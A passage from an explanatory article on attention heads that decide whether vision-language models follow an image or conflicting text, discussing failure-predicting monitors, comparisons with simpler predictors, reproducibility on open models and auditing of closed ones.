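Someone who understands what makes a model follow the image or the text should be able to predict which new inputs it will get wrong. A fair test would calculate a warning score from the heads, set the threshold on one dataset, and count correct and false warnings on another.

Zhang and colleagues found that the source favoured at the instruction tokens usually matches the one favoured at the generated token, even in failures. A monitor could therefore score which source is favoured at the instruction tokens and give a warning when it is the wrong one.

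Suppose the model fails on 10 of 100 items, and the monitor is right on 90% of successes and 90% of failures. The monitor would catch 9 of the 10 failures but also give warnings on 9 of the 90 successes, so half of its warnings would be false.

This monitor also needs both possible answers in advance, because the logit lens compares their scores. Someone who already knows that the photograph supports "two" and the caption supports "three" can read the model's reply instead. A useful monitor would have to predict which source the model will follow without a list of answers, perhaps with a probe on the heads' outputs. Detecting a conflict between the sources, as Jiang and colleagues' probe does, isn't enough.

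Head scores also need to be compared with simpler predictors. When a prompt names no source, the model's uncertainty about each source alone already helps predict which one it will follow. If adding head scores to that predictor doesn't improve it on new data, the heads may still be useful for control, but their scores won't make failures easier to predict.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone with suitable hardware can repeat a head experiment on an open model. Ortu and colleagues released their code and dataset, and their experiments took 20 GPU hours in total, so another group could easily check the unclear Gemma3 baseline. In the revision of *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang and colleagues promise to release all data and code on acceptance, so any code already public may not cover the revised experiments. Publishing complete head scores matters too, because different studies of the same model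 identify different heads.

A closed model is much harder to check. Users can send it conflicting images and text and measure how often it obeys the instruction, but they normally can't see or change a head's output. If the provider says that 40 heads control the choice, outsiders can't verify the claim. It would be better if the provider committed to a list of heads first and then let an independent auditor choose the test items and the heads used as controls. The provider would still run the model, but it couldn't adjust the list to suit the test.

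Results from small open models may not carry over to such systems. The groups led by Hua, Zhang, Jiang, Pan, Lietzow and Ortu all edited heads in open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The knockouts in InternVL3-14B and the crossover depths in the 72B version of Qwen2-VL do not concern individual heads. In larger models, the choice could depend on more heads or occur at a different depth.

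The architecture may matter as well. Ortu and colleagues studied models that process a picture with a separate vision encoder and then pass the result to a language model. They warn that models which combine images and text earlier may exchange information between the two differently.

The tasks are also much tidier than ordinary use. Most of the experiments have one picture, one conflicting text and two short answers that the researchers know in advance. In a real conversation, someone might upload the bench photograph with a long email that mentions three people, and ask whether there is room for one more. The model could reasonably use both sources and reply in several sentences. Without a pair of rival words, researchers couldn't calculate an answer margin, so they would need a different measure before they could rank the heads.
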